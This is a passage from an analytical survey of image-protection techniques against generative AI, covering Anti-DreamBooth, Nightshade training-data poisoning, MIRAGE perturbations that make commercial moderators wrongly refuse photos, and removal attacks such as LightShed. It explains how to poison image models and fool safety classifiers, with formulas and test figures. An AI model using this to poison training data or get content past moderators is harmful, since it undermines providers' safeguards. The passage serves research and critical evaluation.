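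DreamBooth is a fine-tuning method that learns a person's appearance from a handful of photos and ties it to a rare word such as "sks". Its user can then ask for "sks" in any scene. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, tried to make personal photos useless for this. The misuser's model changes as it trains on the altered photos, so the defender has to anticipate the training. Their best method does so by repeating three steps:

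1. Fine-tune a copy of the surrogate model on untouched photos of the person.
2. Alter the photos meant for publication so that this copy reconstructs them badly.
3. Train the surrogate itself on the altered photos, as a misuser would.

Le and colleagues tested this kind of alteration on four photos each of 50 people, and 40 volunteers viewed sets of six generated pictures. Altering the photos reduced the average number of good-quality pictures per set from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. About one picture in five therefore still showed the right person, which matters more than picture quality to someone whom a stranger wants to humiliate.

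The protection weakened quickly when the misuser also had untouched photos:

| Altered photos out of four | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the real person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 |

Le and colleagues say the defence is still effective when half the photos are altered, which seems generous, since two-thirds of the lost similarity has returned by then. Most people already have unaltered photos online, and friends and employers post new ones. Le and colleagues propose that all social media platforms apply the protection, with lawmakers' support.

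### Faster tools and uneven protection

Newer tools are faster and stronger. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, trained a network that protects a photo in about one second, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth. They tested it against nine earlier methods at the same limit of 12/255. The score was the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the real person, so lower scores meant better protection. Unprotected photos scored 0.443, Anti-DreamBooth 0.311 and the new network 0.061. PhotoGuard, a defence against editing, scored 0.151, better than Anti-DreamBooth. One method, SDS, scored 0.498, worse than no protection.

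Much of the new method's strength comes from how it steers the denoiser's error, which is the predicted noise minus the actual noise. Many older defences increase this error without controlling its direction, so the errors from different photos can point different ways and partly cancel. Le and colleagues suspected this in 2023 and tried steering all photos towards one target, but the results were barely better than no protection.

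Park and colleagues' analysis suggests that minimising the squared distance between the error r and a target error r_t also rewards making r smaller, which is the aim of the misuser's training. They instead maximise ⟨r, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖, the component of r along r_t. This gives all the photos a shared error without rewarding a smaller one.

Average results don't show how much protection varies between artworks. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks and found that the same method at the same strength protected some works well and others badly. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. They set a pass mark at the point where about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork got the same setting, 17.8% fell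 short of this mark on one measure of style. Among the quarter that were hardest to protect, 48.4% fell short.

PATINA makes a short trial run on each artwork, predicts how well every setting would work, and picks the weakest one that should be enough. This cut the failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% among the hardest quarter, at the same average visibility. When an imitator first cleans the images with a strong purification method, no setting protects many works. The tool can then only warn the artist before they post, though this is still more informative than an average success rate.

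Both 2026 studies tested older versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to SDXL. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* that researchers have done far less work on autoregressive generators, which build a picture one piece at a time. How well cloaks work against those is mostly unknown.

### Nightshade and the link between a word and an image

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth protect one artist or person from someone who fine-tunes a copy of a model. Nightshade, from the same Chicago group as Glaze, targets the company that trains the base model, and its effects reach everyone who uses that model. Ben Zhao, who co-leads the group with Heather Zheng, told the Chicago Maroon that Glaze is a defence and Nightshade "an offensive deterrent". Nightshade alone gives an artist's own style little protection.

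Image owners who want a model to draw cats when people ask for dogs could post cat pictures with captions about dogs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that this takes 500 to 1,000 pictures, and that a filter comparing pictures with captions catches 89% of them. Nightshade hides the mismatch. It uses an image model to generate a typical cat, then alters a correctly captioned dog photo until its features resemble the cat's, while limiting visible change. People still see a dog that matches its caption, but a model trained on the photo receives features closer to a cat's, paired with the word "dog".

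With 50 Nightshade images in their training data, the tested models drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 they did so more than 84% of the time. Shan and colleagues give two reasons why so few images are enough. First, most words are rare in training data. In one set of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. Second, ordinary dog pictures vary a lot, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel, while Nightshade's altered dog pictures all push the model towards the same typical cat.

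The experimental set-up is probably a third reason. Three of the four models had already finished training, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new images. Pictures related to "fantasy" make up 0.047% of the large dataset, so 100,000 images would include about 47 of them, and 100 poisoned images would outnumber them by about two to one.

For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images had to equal about 2% of the number of clean images related to the word. If that ratio held for a model trained on all 600 million images, poisoning "fantasy" would take about 5,600 images. A large community of artists could produce that many, but it is far more than the 100 for which Nightshade is known.

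The damage from poisoned images spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by rewording a prompt. After training on 200 poisoned images for one word, a model failed on 94% of prompts using the word's closest synonyms and 5% of unrelated prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for a painting by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist.

Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 words with 100 images each made a model worse overall than an image generator from 2017. Alongside the usual 100,000 clean images, those 25,000 poisoned ones would make up a fifth of the training data, a share that no group of artists is likely to reach on the open web.

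### Whether poisoning can deter scraping

The argument for Nightshade is that image owners have no other way to stop companies from training on their images against their wishes. Zhao said on a University of Chicago podcast that it gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". Poison makes scraped images risky to train on, filters can't reliably remove it, and a damaged model is expensive to repair, so paying for licensed images becomes more attractive. According to MediaNama (2024), the researchers aim "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to break models.

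Opt-out lists and do-not-scrape notices are hard to enforce because compliance is voluntary and outsiders can't reliably check it. By the time of the Nightshade paper, large companies had promised to respect such notices, but smaller ones had little reason to.

It's less clear whether enough poisoned images get into training data. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Glaze had 740,000 downloads by June 2023, and Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, later gave a total of 3.75 million. The Glaze Project still maintains Glaze, and its *Glaze and Nightshade* page offers version 2.2, which supports recent graphics cards. But downloads include people who tried a tool once, and they don't show how many altered images are online. Users would probably also have to coordinate, because if some turn "dog" into "cat" and others turn it into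 "car", their images push the model toward different errors. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners agree on shared terms.

The evidence is weakest on whether model makers can filter out poisoned images. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the filter that compares images with their captions caught only 47% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered Nightshade's success by less than 6 percentage points. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), newer methods poison the captioning models, which would make this remedy even less reliable.

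However, Nightshade's designers ran these tests on models they had trained or updated themselves, and they concede that a purpose-built filter might do better. A company with billions of images may also be willing to discard 10% of the clean ones. The tests don't show how well large developers' data cleaning catches the altered images, and the paper reports no case of Nightshade damaging a commercial model.

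Shan and colleagues argue that owners win even if companies can detect and drop Nightshade images, because those images are then no longer used for training. This is right for owners who only want to be left out, provided the company doesn't clean the images and use them anyway. But filtering undercuts the economic argument, because a company that can cheaply drop the poisoned images still has all the others for free, and so has little new reason to buy licences.

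Repairing a poisoned model may also be too cheap to support the argument. Although a model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones, a developer that keeps earlier versions of its model can return to one and lose only what it spent on the update.

A perturbation has the same effect whether or not the trainer had permission, so it can also harm companies that license their training images. Such a company can ask an artist for clean files, but it may also buy a collection to which somebody has uploaded a poisoned copy. Because the damage spreads to related words, it can distort the work of artists who agreed to training, and it affects users who had no say in how the company got its data. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics compare Nightshade to illegal hacking.

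One defence of poisoning is that a poisoned image on an artist's own site harms only models whose makers copy it. This is fairly convincing if the site clearly forbids training, since a company that respects the notice never takes the image. It is much weaker if the image has no notice or others have reposted it, because a careful company then cannot tell what to avoid. Owners who want to deter scraping without hurting companies that ask permission should therefore put a visible opt-out on every poisoned image.

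## Images marked so that an AI service refuses them

Immunization and cloaking disrupt the model that edits a photo or learns from it. A third kind of design instead makes the service around that model refuse the photo. Commercial editing services run a moderator, a safety classifier that checks uploads for prohibited content, and refuse to edit any photo it flags. An image's owner can cause a refusal by altering the photo so that the moderator wrongly flags it, or by adding a mark that the provider has agreed to look for.

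The strongest image editors are closed services, so an image's owner can't use the editors' weights to compute a protective perturbation, and a perturbation computed on an open surrogate model rarely works on these editors. Marking the image so that the service refuses it avoids this problem because the refusal doesn't depend on how the editor works.

### Fooling the moderator

MIRAGE adds a faint change that makes an ordinary photo resemble sexual content to a moderator, while people still see the ordinary photo. Its designers, at the University of Washington and the University of California, Los Angeles, call this "false moderation". They can't see the services' moderators, so they use eight open models that judge what a picture shows. For each model i, the score φᵢ measures how closely the altered photo x + d resembles a set of prohibited examples. The software looks for the perturbation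 d that

maximises φ₁(x + d) + φ₂(x + d) + … + φ₈(x + d), with |dⱼ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value j.

Most of these models accept only small pictures, so the software scores full-resolution crops as well as a shrunken copy of the whole photo. Protecting one photo takes about 15 minutes on a GPU.

*MIRAGE* suggests that its perturbations probably transfer because moderators all check for the same few kinds of content, even though editors differ widely in design. Providers also have reason to set their moderators to refuse when in doubt, because producing a harmful picture is a greater risk to them than refusing a harmless request.

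In June 2026, MIRAGE's designers tested it on 148 images and three services. They compared it with PhotoGuard, TDAE, *BlurGuard* (2025), which shapes its perturbation to survive image processing, and SquareAttack, which searches by trial and error for changes that raise the score on OpenAI's public moderation tool. Every method had the same perturbation limit of 16/255, and those that need an editor's weights used an open Flux model as the surrogate. The table gives the share of edits that each method prevented.

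| Method | OpenAI GPT-Image | Google Gemini | xAI Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| SquareAttack | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

For MIRAGE and SquareAttack, only a refusal counts as prevention. For the rest, an AI judge decided whether the edit had failed. Some of those edits might have failed on unprotected photos too, so even these low figures may overstate how well the older methods work. The photos in the SquareAttack row carried changes of the same maximum size as MIRAGE's, yet the services refused at most 4% of them, so MIRAGE's refusals can't be due to services rejecting any slightly noisy picture.

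The limit of 16/255 is large enough that the changes can be visible. At a limit of 8/255, GPT-Image still refused 90% of 48 photos of people, Gemini 75% and Grok 77%. At 4/255, they refused 50%, 17% and 23% respectively.

The choice of sexual content also matters a lot. When the designers aimed for a resemblance to graphic violence instead, Gemini refused only 27% of the photos and GPT-Image 73%, although Grok still refused 96%. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. It tested older Gemini and GPT editors on safe and unsafe pictures with different instructions. Gemini refused 87% of instructions that openly asked for something unsafe, and GPT refused 82%. But when the picture was unsafe and the instruction was neutral, such as improving the quality, they refused only 24% and 22%. Sexual pictures were the clearest exception. In that category, GPT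 let through 15% of requests involving unsafe pictures, compared with 60% for safe ones.

MIRAGE therefore works regardless of the prompt only because AI services check images closely for sexual content. It probably adds the most protection against requests that sound harmless, such as placing a woman in a bar she has never visited, because the services already refuse most openly abusive requests.

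Ordinary image processing does little to weaken MIRAGE's protection. The services still refused every photo after blurring, heavy JPEG compression, shrinking to half size or a simulated screenshot, and about three-quarters after a social-media-style crop with changes to contrast and sharpness. But when MIRAGE's designers acted as a determined adversary and used open image models to undo the perturbation, the services refused only 6% to 11% of the photos. Some of the resulting edits no longer looked like the same person. If those are also counted as protected, the protected share rises to 48% for GPT-Image, but only to 15% for Gemini and 13% for Grok.

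The adversary in that test used half as many models as the defender and fewer than half as many steps. This weakness will be hard to remove because the defender has to rely on public models, which the adversary can also use, and because the adversary acts after the owner has posted the photo.

### Marks that a provider agrees to check for

MIRAGE works without the provider's cooperation, but only while the provider's moderator keeps making the same mistake. A cooperative mark requires the provider to agree and do some work, but the provider then refuses the photo for the real reason rather than by mistake.

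Banknotes are the oldest precedent. Since about 1996, many have carried a pattern of small rings that lets colour copiers recognise them and refuse to copy them. A group of central banks later developed a separate detection system for personal computers. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. Photoshop still includes it and won't open detailed images of banknotes, according to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*.

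The central banks gave these companies the software for free, according to EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004), which relays a newspaper report that the European Union planned to make such measures compulsory. The companies only had to build it into their products. The central banks also promised to supply approved images to people who wanted to reproduce notes lawfully.

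Personal photos are a harder case than banknotes, which come in few designs and have well-known issuers. Billions of photos are in circulation, and the photographer, the subject and the person who posted a photo may disagree about who can edit it.

Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, designed a cooperative mark for services that learn a person's appearance from a few photos. A misuser can weaken perturbations such as Anti-DreamBooth's by cleaning the photos first, so Li and colleagues add a hidden message that breaks when someone does this:

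1. The software describes the photo by the strengths of coarse and fine patterns, much as JPEG does.
2. A secret random mask reserves about half of these values for the message and leaves the rest for the protective perturbation.
3. The provider reads the message in every uploaded photo and refuses the request if too many of its bits are wrong.

A misuser who uses the photo without cleaning it gets poor pictures, and the AI service refuses the photo if it has been cleaned. With four existing perturbations, this combination protected 100% of the photos after compression, resizing or a stronger cleaning method. Protection fell to 33% when the adversary knew both the mask and the other secret settings.

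The 100% depends, however, on the service refusing every photo that lacks a valid message. Applied to every upload, that rule would block almost all ordinary photos, because they never carried the message. A provider that exempted unmarked photos would need some other way to tell them from cleaned ones. The scheme therefore seems best suited to a service that accepts only registered photos. Such a service would also refuse an unprotected copy of a marked photo, whereas *BlurGuard* concedes that a perturbation no longer helps once an unprotected copy gets out.

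*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) requires more of the provider, who has to retrain the editor's encoder so that it treats any marked photo as a blank picture. Owners send their photos to the provider, who adds the mark by passing them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it with faint traces. Because the provider has trained the encoder to recognise these traces, the mark is meant to survive compression and noise better than an ordinary perturbation. Zeng and colleagues suggest using an existing autoencoder, but if that network is public, anyone could mark any photo, and the editor might also blank out pictures that had passed through it for other reasons.

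A provider can also record the owner's wishes in an account setting instead of marking the photo. In July 2026, Meta introduced Muse Image, which let people make AI pictures from public Instagram photos. Dent (2026), in *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures*, reported that Meta had opted in all public accounts automatically. Owners who objected had to find a switch under "Sharing and Re-use", according to NBC Palm Springs' *How to Stop Instagram AI From Using Your Photos* (2026). Such a setting is cheap and causes no false flags, but it can't protect a copy that someone uploads to another company's editor.

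### Who pays for a false flag

Suppose a woman saves a family photo that her nephew has marked with MIRAGE and asks an AI service to brighten it. The service mistakes it for sexual content and refuses. If it also counts flags against her account, she may lose the account without learning why. If the photo shows a child, the service could even flag it as child abuse material, which is about the worst false accusation it could make. *MIRAGE* counts every refusal as a success and doesn't discuss how else a flag might affect the person who uploads the photo.

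The argument for causing false flags is that people have a strong interest in how others use their faces, and no commercial editor offers them a better way to refuse such use. The owner has altered only their own photo. The service's refusal only slightly inconveniences an honest user, who can ask for an unmarked copy, and it may spare the person in the photo serious harm.

That argument justifies the refusal but not the accusation. The owner chooses to make the photo look like sexual content, and someone else faces the suspicion. An owner could reduce this harm by labelling the photo as marked, and a provider could avoid penalising an account when a flagged picture comes with an innocent request. A milder false signal would also help. The services prohibit some uses of copyrighted material, for example, but MIRAGE's reported results cover only sexual and violent content.

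False flags can also harm people who have nothing to do with the photo. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day, 1,000 of them prohibited, and its moderator catches 900. If 1% of all uploads carry a MIRAGE mark and the moderator flags 90% of those, it produces 9,000 new false flags. Even if it raised no other false flags, only one flag in eleven would be correct. Human reviewers would have far more to check, and the provider might loosen the moderator, letting more abusive pictures through. A tool that protected most people would cause this problem, though a few marked photos would not.

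MIRAGE is therefore hard to defend as a standard feature of social media, but easier to defend when someone has a specific reason to fear abuse and labels the photo. A cooperative mark is fairer because the service can tell the user that the owner doesn't allow edits.

Even an honest mark can block legitimate work. A company might mark the photos it releases of an oil spill so that journalists couldn't use an AI service to sharpen them or blur bystanders' faces. Blurring is a concern because Gemini and GPT already refused about a fifth of requests to make unsafe pictures safer in Yang and colleagues' tests. MIRAGE also doesn't check who owns a photo, so a stranger could mark someone else's picture and repost it.

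A related tool could obstruct fact-checking. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perturbation that makes models that answer questions about pictures refuse to discuss a photo. It is meant to stop strangers from using these models to work out where someone lives, but it could equally stop a reporter from using them to find out where a photo was taken. In both cases the journalist can still use ordinary software and human judgement, so these marks would slow the work more than prevent it.

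*TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a perturbation meant to avoid this drawback by disrupting only edits that add sexual or similarly unsuitable content. This is better for journalists, but it doesn't stop a harmless-sounding request from putting a real person in a damaging scene. With a cooperative mark, the provider could grant exceptions to people with a good reason. Banknote detection shows how badly this can work. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (2025), the photographer Ripps describes how the program blocked a picture of a receipt with some cash. An Adobe employee confirmed the cause but offered no way round it. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* had reported customers' complaints about censorship more than twenty years earlier.

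### When the moderator changes or is missing

A provider could train its moderator on MIRAGE photos labelled as harmless. MIRAGE's designers expect providers to tolerate false flags rather than risk missing real abuse. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support, although they tested question-answering models, not commercial moderators. Retraining weakened their perturbation only partly and made the models less accurate or less efficient.

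But providers have a good reason to fix the weakness, because other researchers have used similar sets of open models to get prohibited requests past moderation. A moderator that isn't fooled by faint changes would be safer for everyone, but it would also end the protection that MIRAGE gives image owners.

The owner may not notice when this happens. MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, which its designers think may reflect unannounced updates. A photo posted one week could have lost much of its protection by the next. A provider can also stop honouring a cooperative mark, but that would break a public commitment.

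An editor that runs on the misuser's own computer may have no moderator. Yang and colleagues tested the open-weight editor Qwen as a hosted service and on their own machines. The service blocked about 7% of requests and the local copy blocked none, even when the instruction was openly harmful. MIRAGE gives very little protection against local editing, and Li and colleagues' scheme loses its check, leaving only the ordinary perturbation. As Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) point out in *VETO*, both approaches depend on safeguards that a misuser with an unrestricted editor doesn't have to keep.

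Against such an editor, the owner has to disrupt the model itself. VETO does this by making the editor take information from the photo indiscriminately, so that it can't pick out the details it needs. On the open-weight editor FLUX.2, it cut successful edits from 81% to 3% in one benchmark, with pixel changes limited to only 4/255. It was less effective on another editor, FIBO-Edit, where 18% of edits in a different benchmark still succeeded even with a higher limit of 16/255.

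MIRAGE tries to put both kinds of protection into one photo by adding a PhotoGuard-style goal to its search. In a few examples, the commercial services refused the photo and a local Flux model produced a degraded edit. But MIRAGE computed the perturbation on that same Flux model, so the examples don't show that the photo is protected against other local editors.

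## Whether altering images protects the people who rely on it

PhotoGuard, MIRAGE and similar tools do well in their designers' main tests, and much worse when somebody uses a different model or processes the picture first. Some security researchers argue that every tool of this kind will have the same trouble. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made the case against tools that alter photos to confuse face recognition. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) extended it to AI editing, and called resistance to all future methods "a nearly impossible requirement". The argument has four premises:

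1. The owner can't change the alteration after publishing the picture.
2. The misuser chooses the tool and any processing later, and can use tools that did not exist when the owner published.
3. The alteration works only to the extent that the misuser's tool resembles the surrogate model.
4. If an alteration is too faint for people to mind, somebody can undo it without spoiling the picture.

If all four hold, an owner can't count on a picture staying protected from someone determined to use it. The protection may still stop less determined people.

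### How well each premise holds

Owners can't alter copies of a picture on other people's computers, but they can replace the copies they still control, which helps against anyone who downloads the picture afterwards. Even in the copies they can't alter, only the pixels are fixed. If an AI provider cooperates, as in the scheme of Zeng and colleagues, it can keep updating the editor that recognises a mark long after the owner posted the photo.

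Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use a game played in rounds to show why a company gains such an advantage from moving second. In each round, users post photos altered with the best method available, and the company adds them to its collection and trains a face recogniser. Suppose that in round five the company finds a training method that resists the alterations from rounds one to three. It can then train on the photos from those three rounds. Faces change slowly, so a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 still works when they are 30. A better alteration in round six doesn't help the users, because the company no longer needs their new photos.

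This proves only that the company wins if it finds such a method while the old photos are still useful. Whether it will is an empirical question, and the early evidence was bad for users. Fawkes, a tool with 500,000 downloads, came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool, worked against MagFace and the other standard recognisers in the test, and failed only against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had themselves fine-tuned on faces.

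Future editing tools matter less when the misuse has to happen soon. A man who wants to humiliate his former partner this week can't wait for a tool released next year, and neither can someone faking a photo of an event in today's news.

The premise about surrogate models also has to be tested, since the toy example showed only that transfer depends on how much two models have in common. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how transfer changes over time by computing perturbations on four leading image classifiers from around 2015. The perturbations fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

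Defenders have tried to make perturbations less dependent on one model. *DiffusionGuard* (2024) reports that its protection held up on other models and against noise removal. However, in March 2026, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested DiffusionGuard and five other protections on 2,100 editing tasks in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. In all six cases, they brought the edits much closer to those of unprotected photos, mainly because the perturbations transferred poorly between differently built models.

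The premise is weakest where many tools share a component or behave alike. Perturbations aimed at a shared vision-language model transferred well between two editors, and *MIRAGE* relies on moderators screening for the same kinds of content.

If an alteration is so faint that people can't tell the altered picture from the original, then the original is by definition an unperturbed version that looks just as good. But the misuser doesn't have the original, and it takes experiments to find out whether they can get close enough to it.

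Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, ran eight experiments using these models against six protection schemes, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes and style copying. They defeated a wide range of protections without adapting their approach to any of them, and larger, more advanced models worked better than older ones. They then redesigned two of the protections to resist the attack, but one survived on only 17% of a small set of face photos and the other failed completely.

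Still, a faint signal can survive editing. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) hid messages in pictures with four watermarking methods, then had an AI model edit the pictures. Depending on the method, they could still read 82% to 97% of the message bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A protective perturbation is harder to preserve because it must keep disrupting a model, not just remain readable. Pleimling and colleagues think the most promising approach is to alter the broad, smooth parts of a picture instead of its fine detail. Nobody has proved that this can't work, so the fourth premise is the most open to doubt.

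### Copying ten artists from protected work

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, put the argument to the test on art. Their study, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, covered Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, a tool with much the same purpose as Glaze. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists with varied styles, and for each artist they:

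1. protected 18 works with each tool, using the strongest settings;
2. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected works, either as they were or after one of four attempts to weaken the protection;
3. generated pictures from ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse";
4. showed each picture to five people beside one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected works.

Judges recruited online said which picture had the higher quality and, separately, which better fitted the artist's style. The score is the share of judgements that favoured the picture made from protected works. A score near 0% means strong protection, and 50% means protection made no difference. The table gives the average scores for quality and then for style.

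| Protection | No attempt to weaken it | Best single method | Best of four methods for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

The last column slightly understates how well the protections work, because it compares the judges' favourite of four pictures with a single picture made from unprotected works. A real forger can also keep the best of four, but can do the same with unprotected works. The column for the best single method is a fairer comparison, and its scores of 39% to 45% show that only a little of the protection was left.

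Glaze's scores when no one tries to weaken it are more worrying for artists. Hönig and colleagues estimate that the original Glaze evaluation implied a score of at most 10%. They got two to three times that because they fine-tuned the model with a standard public script slightly different from the one Glaze's designers had used. A forger who had never heard of Glaze might easily pick the public script.

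Scores varied widely between artists. With the best single method, the quality score for Glaze was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for the painter Edward Hopper. The artist with the low score was hard to imitate even from unprotected works. Fame made little difference. Across the three tools, the method scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. This counts against an earlier reply from Glaze's designers that another removal method had limited effect on artists the base model didn't already know.

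Ten artists is a small sample, and the judges were not artists. Most of the artists approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. Lay judges are still relevant because they resemble the customers an artist could lose. The study also favoured the tools in one respect, by assuming that every picture the artist had online was protected.

### The Glaze team's reply

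The Glaze team confirmed the result for version 1.1 and found "some impact" on version 2.0. Its main technical objection was that removing the protection also removes some of the artist's detail. Faces, textured works and high-contrast works lose the most detail, while flat, smooth styles such as anime and cartoons are the most vulnerable to removal. The team had first tested its own version of the method, and acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

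The Glaze team then released Glaze 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks against the method, and promised a stronger update later. Within months, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results in removing version 2.1's protection as well.

The two sides also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. The team says it will improve Glaze as new attacks appear, and that artists will "re-glaze their images as needed".

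Unlike a virus scanner update, which makes the same computer safer from then on, a Glaze update does nothing for copies of images that others already have. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured a similar problem with Fawkes. One face recogniser failed every time when all of a person's photos carried an improved version of Fawkes, but the recogniser failed only 6% of the time when half the photos carried the original version instead.

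Artists are better placed than this suggests, because people can change their artistic style faster than their face. An illustrator who develops a new style and protects it from the first picture benefits fully from the latest version of the protection, while someone who has worked in one style for twenty years benefits very little.

Hönig and colleagues say that tools with this much publicity should give users very good reason for confidence, and that artists need other kinds of protection. The Glaze team reads their paper as making the broader claim that nobody should release tools that might fail later.

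### LightShed and the detection of poisoned images

Nightshade's value as a deterrent depends on poisoned images getting into training data unnoticed. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. The system could also make the poisoned images usable for training again.

Part of the problem is that artists need software that anyone can download, but anyone can then study the regularities in the images it produces. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by mid-2025.

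LightShed detects far more poisoned images than the filter that Nightshade's designers tested, which missed over half of them. If a company collected 100,000 Nightshade images, LightShed would miss about 20 at its detection rate, too few to do much damage to a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

Shan and colleagues' fallback argument is that companies would at least leave images out of training if they detected the alterations. LightShed also weakens this argument, because a company can now remove the alterations and train on the images.

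The result doesn't carry over to every tool. When Pleimling and colleagues tried LightShed on pictures protected with Mist, participants preferred results from unprotected originals in more than 85% of comparisons. The study had only 15 participants, but the preference was too strong to be chance.

### Casual misuse and partial protection

Defenders of these tools can accept all of this and still make a good case by arguing that most misusers are casual. Such people put a photo into whichever editor they know and give up if the result looks bad. If 1,000 people try to edit protected photos and 950 stop at the first failure, the protection has prevented 95% of the misuse, however easily the other 50 get past it. Salman and colleagues had this in mind when they described PhotoGuard's aim as changing the economics of AI editing.

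The number 950 is invented, because researchers have tested the protections against software, not real misusers. The best evidence on casual misuse comes from Tang and Bharati, who studied perturbations that nobody was trying to remove. They applied four perturbation methods, including PhotoGuard's, to faces, artworks and photos of objects. After a single AI edit, the protected pictures had an average similarity to the original of 0.27 to 0.47, depending on the method, compared with 0.73 for unprotected pictures. The protected pictures also ended up further from their originals than unprotected ones after four steps that mixed AI edits with routine changes such as compression and cropping. They conclude that routine processing alone doesn't usually defeat the protections.

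This supports the defenders, with two reservations. First, a picture can differ greatly from the original and still be what the misuser asked for, as when an editor turned a woman into a witch. Second, the editors in the main tests, InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 2.1, are several years old. A casual misuser today probably uses something newer and may escape the protection without knowing it was there. Earlier tests were less encouraging even about compression, which removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's effect in the DiffVax study.

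Partial protection may sometimes help the person misusing an image. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit thousands of ordinary photos, with and without PhotoGuard. For 54% to 68% of the photos, depending on the measure and the instruction, the edit of the protected copy matched the instruction at least as well as the edit of the original. When they requested a famous art style instead, the range was 68% to 78%. They suggest that the model replaces the perturbation with new content, as it would noise, and that this makes the edit match the text more closely.

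For Glaze and Mist, the share was only 54% to 57%, close to what it would be if the protection made no difference. The scores also measure how well the edit fits the text, not how much of the person is left in it, so an edit that matches the text exactly but keeps nothing from the photo gets a high score and may harm nobody. Tang and colleagues therefore show that PhotoGuard often fails to spoil an edit, but not that it leaves the person in the photo worse off.

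### The charge of false security

A free protection that sometimes works is better than none if people behave the same way with it as without it, but critics doubt that they do. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would have kept their photos offline will post them because they trust the tool. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will likewise be less careful.

Whether a tool that alters images makes people safer depends on how many more photos they post because of it. Suppose the risk of misuse grows in proportion to the number of photos online, and the tool halves the risk for each photo. Someone who posts 50% more photos because of the tool is still safer than before, but someone who posts three times as many is worse off. For a person who would otherwise have posted nothing, any posting adds risk.

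There is little evidence on how people behave when they have tools for altering images. In *Face-Off* (2020), which presents a tool for hiding faces from recognition systems, privacy-conscious participants said they would be willing to upload altered photos. The researchers then had people submit their own photo and asked about the altered copy, with similar results. More than 88% of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed about Glaze wanted to use it. Neither study compared how much people posted with and without a tool.

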